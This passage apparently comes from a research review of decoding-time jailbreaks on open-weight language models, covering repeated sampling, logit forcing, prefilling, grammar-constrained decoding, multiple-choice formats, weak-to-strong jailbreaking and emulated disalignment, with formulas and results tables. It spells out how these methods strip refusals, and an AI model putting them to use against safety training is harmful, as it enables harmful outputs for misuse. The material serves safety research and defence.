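A wider gap between refusing and answering would explain it. Li and Liu found a typical first-token gap of 12.7 logits in Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller relative of the models in JailbreakRadar. With the gap of 4 in the two-token example, 50 tries would have a 60% chance of drawing the answer token at least once at a temperature of 1, and an almost 100% chance at 2. With a gap of 12.7, those chances would fall to about 0.015% and 8%. Raising the temperature further would produce more nonsense.

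Without the same measurement for Llama 2, this is only a plausible guess. The Llama generations also differ in much besides their safety training.

The newer models are still vulnerable to repeated attempts when the prompt changes each time. In data that Schaeffer and colleagues analysed, where the attacker altered the prompt at random on each try, Llama 3 8B eventually complied with all 159 harmful requests. Feng and colleagues randomly changed letters and capitals in requests to Llama 3.1 8B and succeeded on 88% or 98% of them within 1,000 tries, depending on the judge. Changing the prompt may produce more useful variety than changing the temperature, and 1,000 tries is also twenty times as many as Chu and colleagues used.

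### Measurements on newer models

Few studies seem to vary only the temperature and random seed on recent models. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on 876 harmful requests, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Another language model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

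Between 18% and 28% of the requests, depending on the model, changed label at least once across the 20 replies. When only the seed varied, the average share of requests that changed label rose with temperature, from 7.8% at a temperature of 0 to 19.4% at 1. Yet full compliance was least common at a temperature of 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that the models may have been less coherent at that temperature rather than safer. This fits the Llama 2 results, where looser settings made replies more varied without making the average reply much more harmful.

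Some of the instability is less worrying because many of the changes were between refusing and partly complying. If partial compliance counts as refusal, the average share of requests that changed label falls from 24.9% to 11.4%. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while requests about self-harm were almost perfectly stable. Some changes also came from the judge or from tiny hardware rounding differences that can alter the text even under greedy decoding.

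Larsen also estimated that, where a model had complied at least once, an attacker would need a median expected two tries to get the first success. These cases make up only 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, or 13%. For each of the rest, none of the twenty replies fully complied, though the success rate could still be a few percent per try. All four models have 12 billion parameters or fewer, and Larsen cautions that larger or closed models may behave differently.

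## What happens when the opening or the form of the reply is fixed in advance?

An attacker who loosens the sampling settings has to keep sampling until a reply happens to start without a refusal. Anyone who controls decoding can instead fix the first few tokens of the reply, which makes a refusal less likely. They can also restrict the whole reply to a form that has no place for the usual refusal, such as computer code, which can make refusing impossible.

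### Forcing a token through its logit

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models*, chose the tokens they wanted and raised their logits. (They published the work again in 2024 as *Jailbreak Open-Sourced Large Language Models via Enforced Decoding*.) Wherever they wanted a particular token $t$, they changed the logits just before the draw:

$$z' = z + \delta \cdot m_t$$

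Here $z$ is the list of logits for the whole vocabulary, $m_t$ is a list with a 1 in the place of token $t$ and 0 everywhere else, and $\delta$ is a positive number. Because the softmax takes exponentials, adding $\delta$ to one logit multiplies that token's odds against every other token by $e^{\delta}$. If the token had probability $P(t)$ before, it now has

$$P'(t) = \frac{e^{\delta} P(t)}{1 - P(t) + e^{\delta} P(t)}$$

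Suppose a token starts with a probability of one in a million. Adding 10 to its logit raises the probability to about 2%, and adding 20 raises it to 99.8%. No token starts with a probability of exactly zero, so an attacker can in effect choose any token in the vocabulary by adding a large enough $\delta$ to its logit. Raising the temperature can't do this, because it never changes which token is most likely.

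Zhang, Guo and colleagues tried this on 520 harmful requests and four then-current open-weight models, each with six or seven billion parameters. They forced each reply to begin with a short agreeable phrase and replaced certain negative words later in the reply with their opposites as the model generated it. Another language model judged whether the replies were harmful. For comparison, they asked for the same opening in the prompt without changing the decoding.

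| Model | Opening requested in the prompt | Opening forced | Opening and later words forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 87% | 81% | 91% |
| ChatGLM2 6B | 54% | 84% | 87% |
| Marcoroni 7B | 64% | 84% | 89% |
| Llama-2-LoRA 7B | 24% | 64% | 69% |

The full attack got harmful answers to 69% to 91% of the requests, and the opening alone accounts for most of that. On Vicuna, asking for the opening worked about as well as forcing it. On the other three models, forcing it worked much better, probably because a model can ignore an instruction in the prompt but can't remove a token that is already in its reply.

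When Zhang, Guo and colleagues cut the forced phrase to a single word, the full attack's success rate fell from 87% to 56% on ChatGLM2 and from 69% to 33% on the Llama-2 model. On the other two models, it fell by only about six percentage points.

### Prefilling is the same intervention

Nothing in the network's input marks which tokens of the reply came from an ordinary draw and which came from an attacker. There is therefore no need to adjust any logits. The attacker can write the first $k$ tokens of the reply, $\hat{y}_{1:k}$, and start decoding after them:

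$$y_{k+1} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

Fixing the opening of the reply in advance is called prefilling. Logit forcing becomes prefilling as $\delta$ grows without limit. *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks* (2023) was the first work to demonstrate prefilling as an attack on open-weight models. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* also recommends it to developers as a way to get output in a fixed format and to keep a model in character, although Anthropic notes that some of its models reject prefilled requests.

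A little probability shows why prefilling can succeed where ordinary sampling fails. The chance of a harmful reply is a sum over all the openings $o$ that the reply might have:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid x) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid x)\; P(\text{harm} \mid x, o)$$

Training can make this sum small by making compliant openings rare or by making harm unlikely even after a compliant opening. Shallow alignment relies mostly on the rarity of compliant openings, and prefilling removes that protection. Suppose a compliant opening occurs in one of every 10,000 replies and 80% of its continuations are harmful. This opening then leads to harm in 0.008% of replies in ordinary use, but in 80% of replies when an attacker prefills it.

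### Why the model carries on

Prefilling can make a model answer a request even though its activations still indicate that the request is harmful. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) shows this in several small models. Kwon trained a classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the activations at the last token of the prompt. Prefilling can't alter those activations, because later tokens don't affect earlier positions in these networks. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, prefilling cut the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 100% to 3%. On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), the classifier still gave the requests that the model now answered an average score of 0.98, compared with 0.06 for harmless requests. The refusal rate fell slightly less in two larger models, from 98% to 24% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium.

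So the information about harm is present, but it doesn't control the reply. Either the opening suppresses a mechanism that safety training built, or the model is continuing the text as any language model would. To find out which, Kwon blocked attention from the early tokens of the reply back to the prefilled ones. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of replies with harmful content fell from 51% to 18%. Blocking the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt had almost no effect.

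Kwon repeated the test on the base version of the model, which has no trained safety mechanism to suppress. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, and the control again had no effect. A 7-billion-parameter base model gave nearly the same result. The effect of prefilling therefore seems to be mostly ordinary text continuation, which Lyu and colleagues call autoregressive consistency. Safety training adds a fallback, so the aligned model tends to refuse when the opening's influence weakens, while the base model just gives a worse answer.

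Blocking attention brought back refusal on only about a fifth of the requests, so much of the opening's influence must come through other mechanisms. Kwon found one in the part of each layer that processes each position separately, and it was also present in the base model. The detailed tests covered only the prefilled tokens and the 18 tokens after them, in models of at most 7 billion parameters.

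Longer openings were also harder to undo. In a separate test, Kwon added a signal for harmfulness back into the activations during the reply. After a very short opening, the model went back to refusing 86% of the requests. After a long opening that firmly committed it to answering, it refused at most 12%. This fits the weaker results Zhang, Guo and colleagues got with a single forced word.

### Fifty models and 23 kinds of opening

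*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) reports the widest test of prefilling. The study compared 23 kinds of opening on 50 open-weight models from six developers, with five different openings of each kind for every request. Most of the 179 requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All were unambiguously harmful, which avoids a weakness of JailbreakRadar, whose question set included some harmless questions.

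Two automated judges scored every reply without seeing the prefilled opening. One rated how much the reply would help someone cause harm, on a scale from 0 to 5, and the other classified it as harmful or not. Struppek and colleagues rescaled both scores to run from 0 to 1 and counted a reply as a success only if both were at least 0.8. They counted harmful text even if the model ended its reply with a refusal.

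Let $S(r,a)$ equal 1 if any of the five openings of kind $a$ succeeded on request $r$, and 0 otherwise. With $R$ requests in total, the study reports two rates:

$$\text{best} = \max_a \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r} S(r,a) \qquad\qquad \text{any} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r} \max_a S(r,a)$$

The "best" rate assumes an attacker who uses the same strategy for every request and tries it five times on each. The "any" rate assumes an attacker who tries all 23 strategies, which takes 115 tries per request. The best strategy for each model was identified from the results, so a real attacker would first need to find it.

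Even unchanged requests will sometimes succeed in 115 tries, so Struppek and colleagues also sent every request 115 times without prefilling. Most earlier studies of decoding attacks had not done this. DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests at least once with no attack, so prefilling could add at most 17 points to its "any" rate. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking and Alibaba's two Qwen3-Next models refused most reliably at baseline, so their results show the effect of prefilling more clearly.

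The best single strategy succeeded on 74% of requests to Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% of requests to Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, the Instruct version of Qwen3-Next and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. With every strategy available, the success rate was close to 100% for nearly all the models, though among the large recent ones the Thinking version of Qwen3-Next was an exception at 75%. The reasoning models' robustness depended on an intact reasoning stage, and the GPT-OSS figures here come from tests in which that stage was not intact.

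Larger models were no safer than smaller ones from the same family, and in the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family they were easier to attack. But Struppek and colleagues made this comparison with the "any" rate, which is so close to its ceiling in most families that it would hide a modest advantage for larger models.

They also compared prefilling with attacks that edit a model's weights to remove refusal. They tested three edited models, with five plain tries per request.

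| Model | Best prefilling strategy, 5 tries | Any strategy, 115 tries | Refusal edited out, 5 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | about 32% | 75% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | over 90% | close to 100% | 91.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | over 90% | at least 99% | 98.3% |

Struppek and colleagues note that the edited models roughly match prefilling with all strategies. When both attacks had the same number of tries, their success rates were also close on the Instruct model, and perhaps on GPT-OSS, but editing was more than twice as successful on the Thinking model. Prefilling doesn't require changing the weights, but it took many more attempts to match editing against the most resistant model.

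### Which openings work

Averaged over six large recent models, the most successful strategy worked on 74% of requests, while a plain, general phrase of agreement worked on only 20%. A similar phrase worked on 64% to 84% of requests in the 2023 tests. Those tests used different requests, a different judge and only one reply per request, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the drop suggests that recent models resist the simplest openings, though they remain vulnerable to others.

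*Sockpuppetting* (2026) reports equally uneven results on one model each from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. On the Qwen model, the best opening succeeded on 98% of 100 harmful requests and the next best on just over 60%. The openings ranked differently on the other two models. This may be because a model is less likely to continue from an opening unlike its normal style. Even the weakest opening did better than the strings that GCG adds to the prompt.

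Of the three models, the Qwen model complied least often when no attack was used, yet it was the easiest to attack. With so few models, this may be a coincidence, but it shows that a high refusal rate on plain requests is a poor guide to how a model behaves once someone else has written the opening of its reply.

All of these success rates come from automated scoring. Struppek and colleagues reviewed some replies by hand and found a few false positives and false negatives, but they didn't check whether the harmful answers were factually correct. Prefilling can also make a model worse at hard problems, so a reply scored as a success may be of limited use.

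### When the required form excludes a refusal

Programs that use language models often need output in an exact form. A programmer may want code that runs, with no chat around it. *Grammar-constrained decoding* guarantees this. A grammar here is a set of rules that defines which strings of tokens are valid, for example which ones are valid Python. At each step the software works out the set $V_G$ of tokens that could still lead to a valid result, gives every other token a probability of zero, and rescales the rest:

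$$P_G(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\;\mathbf{1}[\,y_t \in V_G\,]}{\sum_{v \in V_G} P(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't. The software subtracts infinity from the logit of every token that the grammar rules out, whereas logit forcing adds a large number to one logit.

If the output must be valid Python, the model can't apologise in plain English. If every refusal it has learned lies outside the required grammar, the probability of refusing is exactly zero, however strong the safety training was. Suppose the model puts 99.9% of its probability on words that begin a refusal and 0.1% on tokens that begin a program. The grammar mask removes the refusal words and scales the remaining 0.1% up to 100%. The relative odds among the programs stay the same, and ordinary refusal training may have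 done little to shape them, because its examples of safe behaviour are sentences.

A grammar constrains the reply more than prefilling does. After a prefilled opening, the model can still change course and refuse, as Qwen2.5-7B did for about a quarter of Kwon's requests. Under a grammar, it can't refuse in the usual way at any point, but it can still write harmless code, and most programming languages allow comments in ordinary English, where it could refuse. The grammar therefore rules out the response that training made most likely, but which of the remaining responses the model gives still depends on the model.

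Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, sent 502 requests for malicious code, from two collections, to ten models, with and without constraining the output to a standard Python grammar. They averaged the results of three runs, so the rates are for a single reply, not the best of several. With the grammar, the average success rate rose from 54.9% to 81.8% on the five models they ran themselves, and from 22.0% to 67.4% on the five they reached through commercial services. Rates also rose, though they were lower, on a stricter test of whether the code did what the request asked for. A language model judged the replies, and its judgments matched people's on 87% of a sample of 100.

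The increase varied widely between models. On one of the two collections, MiniMax-M2.7 rose from 20% to 86%, while Llama-3-8B rose only from 60% to 63%. Many of the models that the researchers ran themselves already answered most of these requests without the grammar, so it had less room to raise their rates.

GPT-5's rate rose from 32% to 55% on the same collection. When the attack failed, the model often produced the same stock piece of code, which does nothing. The rate rose to 70% when Zhang, Lu and Li changed the grammar to exclude that code, which shows that a single safe response is a weak defence if the attacker decides which responses are allowed.

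### Training a model to be safe inside a format

That weakness shaped the remedy that Zhang, Lu and Li propose. They trained models to respond to malicious requests with varied, harmless code that has nothing to do with the request, but only when a refusal in words isn't available. The method teaches an order of preference:

$$\text{refusal in words} \;\succ\; \text{harmless code} \;\succ\; \text{harmful code}$$

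In ordinary use, the model can give the response it prefers most, which is a refusal. When a grammar restricts its output to code, it can only write harmful or harmless code, and it should write the harmless kind.

To teach this they used direct preference optimization, a standard method that learns from pairs of replies. For a preferred reply $y^+$ and a worse reply $y^-$, training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y^+) - s(y^-)\big), \qquad s(y) = \beta \log \frac{P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

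where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method reacts to changes in probability. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the preferred reply, relative to where it started, by more than that of the worse one. Zhang, Lu and Li built the pairs from 2,000 malicious requests, with five samples of harmless code for each. They also trained on 40,000 normal programming tasks to protect the models' coding ability. As a comparison, they trained other copies in the usual way, with refusals in words preferred to harmful code.

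| Model, under a Python grammar | Original | Usual refusal training | Proposed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 83.1% | 77.4% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.3% | 45.5% | 5.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.7% | 46.6% | 7.9% |

The usual training worked much better when the models could answer freely than when a grammar constrained their output, because the grammar blocked the refusals they had learned. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the training cut the attack success rate from 28% to 5% without the grammar, but only from 83% to 77% with it.

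The proposed training made some models worse at programming. Llama-3-8B's average first-attempt score on two standard sets of programming problems fell from 53.7% to 46.9%, a slightly smaller drop than under the usual training. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B lost less than two points, and Qwen2.5-7B gained about two.

Zhang, Lu and Li also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and revises the grammar up to ten times for each request. Success rates stayed between 4% and 13%, but the researchers scored only the reply from the final round. An attacker would keep the best reply from any round, so the true risk from repeated attempts could be higher.

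### Multiple choice and single letters

Asking for a certain format in the prompt can also weaken refusal, even when the model can still choose any token. This is strictly a change to the prompt, but it helps separate the effect of the format from the effect of masking tokens.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Choices Become Risks*, turned 300 harmful requests into multiple-choice questions in which all four options were harmful. They tested 14 models in Chinese and English, and didn't count a reply that gave only a letter as a success. On the Chinese questions, the attack's success rate rose from 0% when the requests were asked openly to 72% in multiple-choice form for DeepSeek-V3.2, and from 1% to 31% for GPT-4o. The rate stayed below 6% for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on questions written by people, but was far higher for both on questions written by other models.

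Adding a fifth option, to refuse, made the attack much less successful on some models. On the English questions, it cut the success rate from 96.7% to 6.7% on DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 34.3% to 1.3% on GPT-4o. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell only from 70.0% to 64.7%, and the model picked the new option just 2% of the time. Chen and colleagues had more success fine-tuning that model on 210 harmful questions paired with refusals and 210 harmless ones in the same format, which cut the attack's success rate on 60 new harmful questions from 65% to zero. An earlier attempt without the harmless questions had taught the model to refuse multiple-choice questions in general.

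Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, studied what happens inside a model when it must answer with a single letter. They tested two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. They also rewrote the questions without options and sampled eight to ten open answers to each. Both models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even of questions that Llama usually refused when asked openly, and they answered those questions correctly about as often as the rest.

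The researchers then added the parts of the prompt one at a time. With only the question and its options, the probability that Llama's next token would begin a refusal was about 0.5 on the questions it usually refused openly. Adding a sentence explaining that the question was multiple-choice made little difference. An instruction to reply with only a letter caused most of the change, cutting the probability to about 0.05. Qwen3-8B behaved similarly.

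Chen and colleagues had considered the options more important, because removing them cut the attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 31% to 9%. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the studies used different models and questions, and one scored the harmful content of whole answers while the other measured the probability of a refusal at the first token.

In Llama, the correct letter suddenly became likely at around layers 15 to 18. When the question was open, the signal for refusal instead built up gradually from about layer 11. To test whether choosing a letter holds refusal back, Epifantsev and colleagues switched off the ten attention heads, small units within the attention layers, that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%, while switching off random heads in the same layers did not change it. The increase was small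 and didn't appear in Qwen3-8B, so the evidence for the causal explanation comes from one model.

Developers and governments use tests like WMDP to judge how dangerous a model might be. These results suggest that a high score indicates what a model knows but is very little evidence of whether it would refuse to share that knowledge. An evaluator who compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters can't observe a refusal, because this method ignores all other tokens, just as a grammar would exclude them.

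## How can one model's probabilities be used to steer another's?

An attacker who forces tokens into a reply has to decide which ones to force. The predictions of two other language models can settle this at every step, if one of them answers harmful requests and the other refuses them. The attacker takes the difference between their predictions and adds it to the predictions of the target model:

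$$\log p'(v) = \log p(v) + \lambda\big(\log p_{\text{unsafe}}(v) - \log p_{\text{safe}}(v)\big) - \log Z$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability that the target gives to token $v$, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction, and $Z$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. *JULI* (Wang, Hu and Wagner, 2025) uses essentially this formula to describe two published attacks, weak-to-strong jailbreaking and emulated disalignment, which differ in which models fill the formula's three places.

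Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product:

$$p'(v) \propto p(v)\left(\frac{p_{\text{unsafe}}(v)}{p_{\text{safe}}(v)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a token ten times as likely under the unsafe model as under the safe one has its weight multiplied by ten, while tokens equally likely under both keep their weight. The correction covers the whole vocabulary and changes with the text so far, so the method doesn't need a hand-written opening phrase.

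### Where the arithmetic came from

Researchers first used this arithmetic to improve models' behaviour. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on toxic online comments and another on harmless ones. They subtracted the toxic copy's logits from the harmless copy's and added the difference to the original GPT-2's logits, which made toxic text less likely. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 52% to about 12%, and fine-tuned models much smaller than the one being steered worked just as well.

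The same pair of models can steer another model in either direction. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues trained one copy on positive film reviews and another on negative ones. Without steering, GPT-2 continued neutral prompts positively 50% of the time. The correction raised the share to 94%, and reversing its sign lowered the share to 4%.

A related method, contrastive decoding, uses only two models and subtracts a small model's scaled log probabilities from a large model's. In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) returned to using three models, to separate what a model learns in pretraining from what it learns in fine-tuning. They took the difference between the predictions of a small fine-tuned model and its base model, called the "behavior delta", and added it to the predictions of a large base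 model. This achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that came from using a large fine-tuned model instead of a small one. An attacker could therefore want to use the same method, because the small models can supply the behaviour while much of the knowledge comes from the large one.

### Weak-to-strong jailbreaking

In weak-to-strong jailbreaking, the target $p$ is a large aligned model, such as Llama-2-70B-Chat. The safe model is a small aligned model from the same family, such as Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the unsafe model is a copy of it fine-tuned to answer harmful requests. Subtracting the safe model's predictions from the unsafe model's leaves mostly the effect of the harmful fine-tuning, which Zhao and colleagues add to the large model's predictions.

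Suppose there are only two possible first tokens, one that begins an answer and one that begins a refusal. The large model gives the answer token a probability of 0.02, the small unsafe model 0.90 and the small safe model 0.05. With $\lambda=1$, the weights are

$$\text{answer: } 0.02 \times \frac{0.90}{0.05} = 0.36 \qquad \text{refusal: } 0.98 \times \frac{0.10}{0.95} \approx 0.10$$

Rescaling gives the answer token a probability of about 0.78, so a model that would have refused 98% of the time now usually starts to answer.

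Writing $g$ for each model's logit gap between refusing and answering makes the example easier to generalise. With $\lambda=1$, the gaps simply add:

$$g' = g_{\text{large}} - g_{\text{safe}} + g_{\text{unsafe}}$$

If the large model and the small safe model refuse equally strongly, their gaps cancel and the mixture answers as often as the unsafe model. In the example, the large model refuses more strongly than the small safe one, so the mixture answers 78% of the time instead of 90%. The attack therefore depends on the small safe model closely matching the large model's refusals.

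The correction fades as the reply grows, because the predictions of the safe and unsafe models converge. The ratio of their probabilities approaches 1, so the large model generates the rest of the reply mostly from its own predictions. Zhao and colleagues describe the attack as an automated form of prefilling.

They also checked whether the large model was just copying the small unsafe one. BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share, was 0.16 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. A measure of similarity in meaning was much higher, at 0.79 to 0.87. One would expect similar scores from two separately written answers to the same question, so these results don't settle how much the large model contributed.

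All three models need the same vocabulary, because the formula compares probabilities token by token. Models from one family usually share a vocabulary. For models that don't, an attacker would have to match up the tokens first.

The amount of extra computation depends on the size of the helpers. Two 7-billion-parameter models beside a 70-billion-parameter one add about 20%. Helpers cut down to 1.3 billion parameters each add only 3.7%, but with them the attack's success rate on the 70-billion-parameter model fell to 74%. Running time can increase by more than these parameter counts suggest. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 1.39 seconds with two 1-billion-parameter helpers beside an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.70 seconds for a single fine-tuned model.

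### Over 99% on five models

Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on five open-weight models and two sets of harmful requests. It succeeded on at least 99% of the requests in every case. These are the results for AdvBench, the larger set, with 520 requests:

| Target model | No attack | Weak-to-strong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 0.2% | 99.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.3% | 99.4% |
| Baichuan2-13B | 67.7% | 99.2% |
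| Vicuna-13B | 85.0% | 100% |
| InternLM-20B | 92.1% | 100% |

The two Llama 2 results are striking, but the other three provide much less evidence about the attack, because those models already answered most of the requests without it.

An attack counted as successful if the reply contained none of a list of refusal phrases. This method greatly overstated success in Nguyen and colleagues' test on Llama 2, but here paid raters agreed with it on all 100 replies they read from the attacked 13-billion-parameter Llama model. They agreed less well with the automated harmfulness scores, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.47.

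Those harm scores are still useful for comparing attacks. On Llama-2-70B, trying 20 temperatures and keeping the most harmful reply succeeded on 80% of AdvBench by keyword matching, but GPT-4 rated the replies only 1.75 out of 5 for harmfulness. Weak-to-strong replies averaged 4.07, compared with 3.47 for the small unsafe model alone, which is some evidence that the large model made the answers more harmful as well as more fluent.

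The attack doesn't change the large model's weights, but the attacker still has to retrain the small one. When Zhao and colleagues used an ordinary base model as the unsafe helper instead, the success rate on AdvBench fell to 40% on Llama-2-13B and 36% on Llama-2-70B. A base model isn't trained either to refuse or to answer harmful requests, so its predictions steer the large model less strongly towards an answer.

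### Running safety training backwards

The method in *Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) needs no harmful fine-tuning. It uses a base model as both the target and the unsafe model in the formula, and subtracts the aligned version of that model. The aim is to take the change that safety training made and apply it in the opposite direction.

The derivation starts from the formula for ideal reward training, in which the aligned model is the base model with its replies reweighted according to a reward $r$. Write $\pi_{\text{base}}$ and $\pi_{\text{align}}$ for the probabilities before and after alignment, and fold the constant $\beta$ into the reward. Solving the formula for the reward then gives

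$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{align}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + \log Z(x)$$

The last term comes from the formula's divisor and is the same for every reply to a given prompt. Anyone with both models can therefore recover the reward, up to that constant, without seeing the training data. If alignment made the model safer, this reward should be higher for safe replies than for harmful ones. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in pairs of safe and harmful replies for all the model families they examined.

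Now imagine training the base model to make this reward as low as possible, with the usual penalty for drifting away from where it started:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\alpha\, r(x,y)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The number $\alpha$ controls how hard training pushes. The problem has the same form as before, with $-\alpha r$ in place of $r$, so it has the same form of solution:

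$$\pi_{\text{reversed}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}\, e^{-\alpha r} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{align}}}{\pi_{\text{base}}}\right)^{-\alpha} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha+1}}{\pi_{\text{align}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

Nobody has to carry out the training, because the two existing models already determine its ideal result.

This is exact for whole replies, but a language model writes one token at a time. Zhou and colleagues apply the same ratio separately at each token, a shortcut they take from Mitchell and colleagues:

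$$\tilde\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{\alpha+1}}{\pi_{\text{align}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{\alpha}}$$

The exact method would also have to weight each token by all the replies that could follow it. The shortcut treats all tokens as leading to equally promising replies, so it can choose a token that leads to a poor one.

Bach and colleagues tested a defence that uses the same arithmetic in the opposite direction, starting from the aligned model and moving further from the base model.

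### What does this add for someone who has the base model?

An attacker needs the base model to run emulated disalignment, and a base model already answers many harmful requests. It is therefore more useful to compare the attack's results with the base model's than with the aligned model's.

Zhou and colleagues tested emulated disalignment on four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three datasets. They split each dataset into safe and harmful queries and used two automated judges to score the replies. Emulated disalignment produced the highest rate of harmful replies in 43 of the 48 combinations, and all five exceptions were on harmful queries. Half of the combinations involve safe queries, and the 48 results aren't independent because both judges scored the same replies.

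Zhou and colleagues also gave the base model a system prompt telling it to be malicious, both in the attack and when they tested the base model alone. Another comparison applied the same arithmetic to the base model under two system prompts, one malicious and one benign, without an aligned model.

For an attacker, harmful replies to harmless questions are of little use. Averaging the published rates over harmful queries alone gives the following:

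| Model family | Base model alone | Base model contrasted with itself | Emulated disalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 32% | 39% | 43% |
| Llama 2 | 32% | 38% | 46% |
| Mistral | 27% | 30% | 38% |
| Alpaca | 42% | 59% | 62% |

The attack raises harmfulness by 11 to 20 percentage points over the base model alone, but by only 3 to 8 points over contrasting the base model with itself. Using the aligned model therefore strengthens the attack, though much of the harm is available without it. Zhou and colleagues report that their method doubles the harmfulness of base models. This is roughly true of the average across all queries, including safe ones, but the increase on harmful queries is about 35% to 50%.

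### Do safer models become more dangerous when reversed?

Zhou and colleagues argue that the more effort goes into making a model safe, the more harm it can do when someone reverses the alignment. A two-token example shows why this might happen. Suppose the base model begins to answer a harmful request with a probability of 0.30, and $\alpha=1$. If the aligned model's probability is 0.10, reversal raises the base model's to 0.62. If the aligned model is safer, at 0.02, reversal raises the base model's to 0.90, because reversal shifts the probability further when alignment has changed it more.

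To test this, the researchers trained models on the same safety data while varying the strength of the reward over a 64-fold range, then reversed each one. Over most of the range, the safer a model was, the more harmful it became after reversal. The reversed models were more harmful than models the researchers had directly trained to be harmful.

The pattern did not hold at the strongest settings, where the aligned models were safest. There, emulated disalignment did much worse than direct training, and a stronger reversal made it worse still. The reversed models tended to write very short replies, which left little room for harmful content. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the token-by-token shortcut caused the problem. They found that the safest models needed a weaker reversal, and they also mostly used a small $\alpha$ in their tests on public models.

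That adjustment weakens the claim further. If $r^*$ is the original safety reward and $\beta$ is the training penalty, the ideal reversed model is

$$\pi_{\text{reversed}} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}\, e^{-(\alpha/\beta)\, r^*}$$

Only the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ matters, so doubling the strength of alignment has the same effect on the reversed model as doubling $\alpha$, which an attacker can do freely. In the ideal case, then, stronger alignment training gives an attacker no advantage they couldn't get by raising $\alpha$. In practice, it could still help the attacker if it gave a cleaner signal of which replies are harmful, but the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of strength.

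*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a different method. Models that started out better aligned deteriorated more when researchers fine-tuned them on insecure code, with a correlation of −0.60. This is weak evidence about reversing probabilities, because fine-tuning changes the weights and because a model that starts out better aligned has more alignment to lose.

### Tests on newer models

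Later researchers have had mixed results with both attacks. Wang and colleagues tried them on AdvBench, with GPT-4o-mini scoring the harmfulness of the replies up to a maximum of 5:

| Target model | No attack | Weak-to-strong | Emulated disalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.04 | 1.64 | 2.96 |
| Llama-3-3B | 1.21 | 1.56 | 4.22 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.40 | 2.38 | 4.10 |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 1.40 | 1.37 | 4.28 |
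| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.04 | 3.82 | 1.26 |

Weak-to-strong jailbreaking had a much smaller effect here than expected from its 99% success rates. Zhao and colleagues had also reported over 95% success on Llama-3-70B, using an 8-billion-parameter helper and judging success by keyword matching. Wang and colleagues used a stricter kind of judge and, at least for Llama-3-8B, helpers of only 1 billion parameters. Either the stricter judge or the smaller helpers could explain the gap, and tiny helpers had already lowered the success rate in the original tests.

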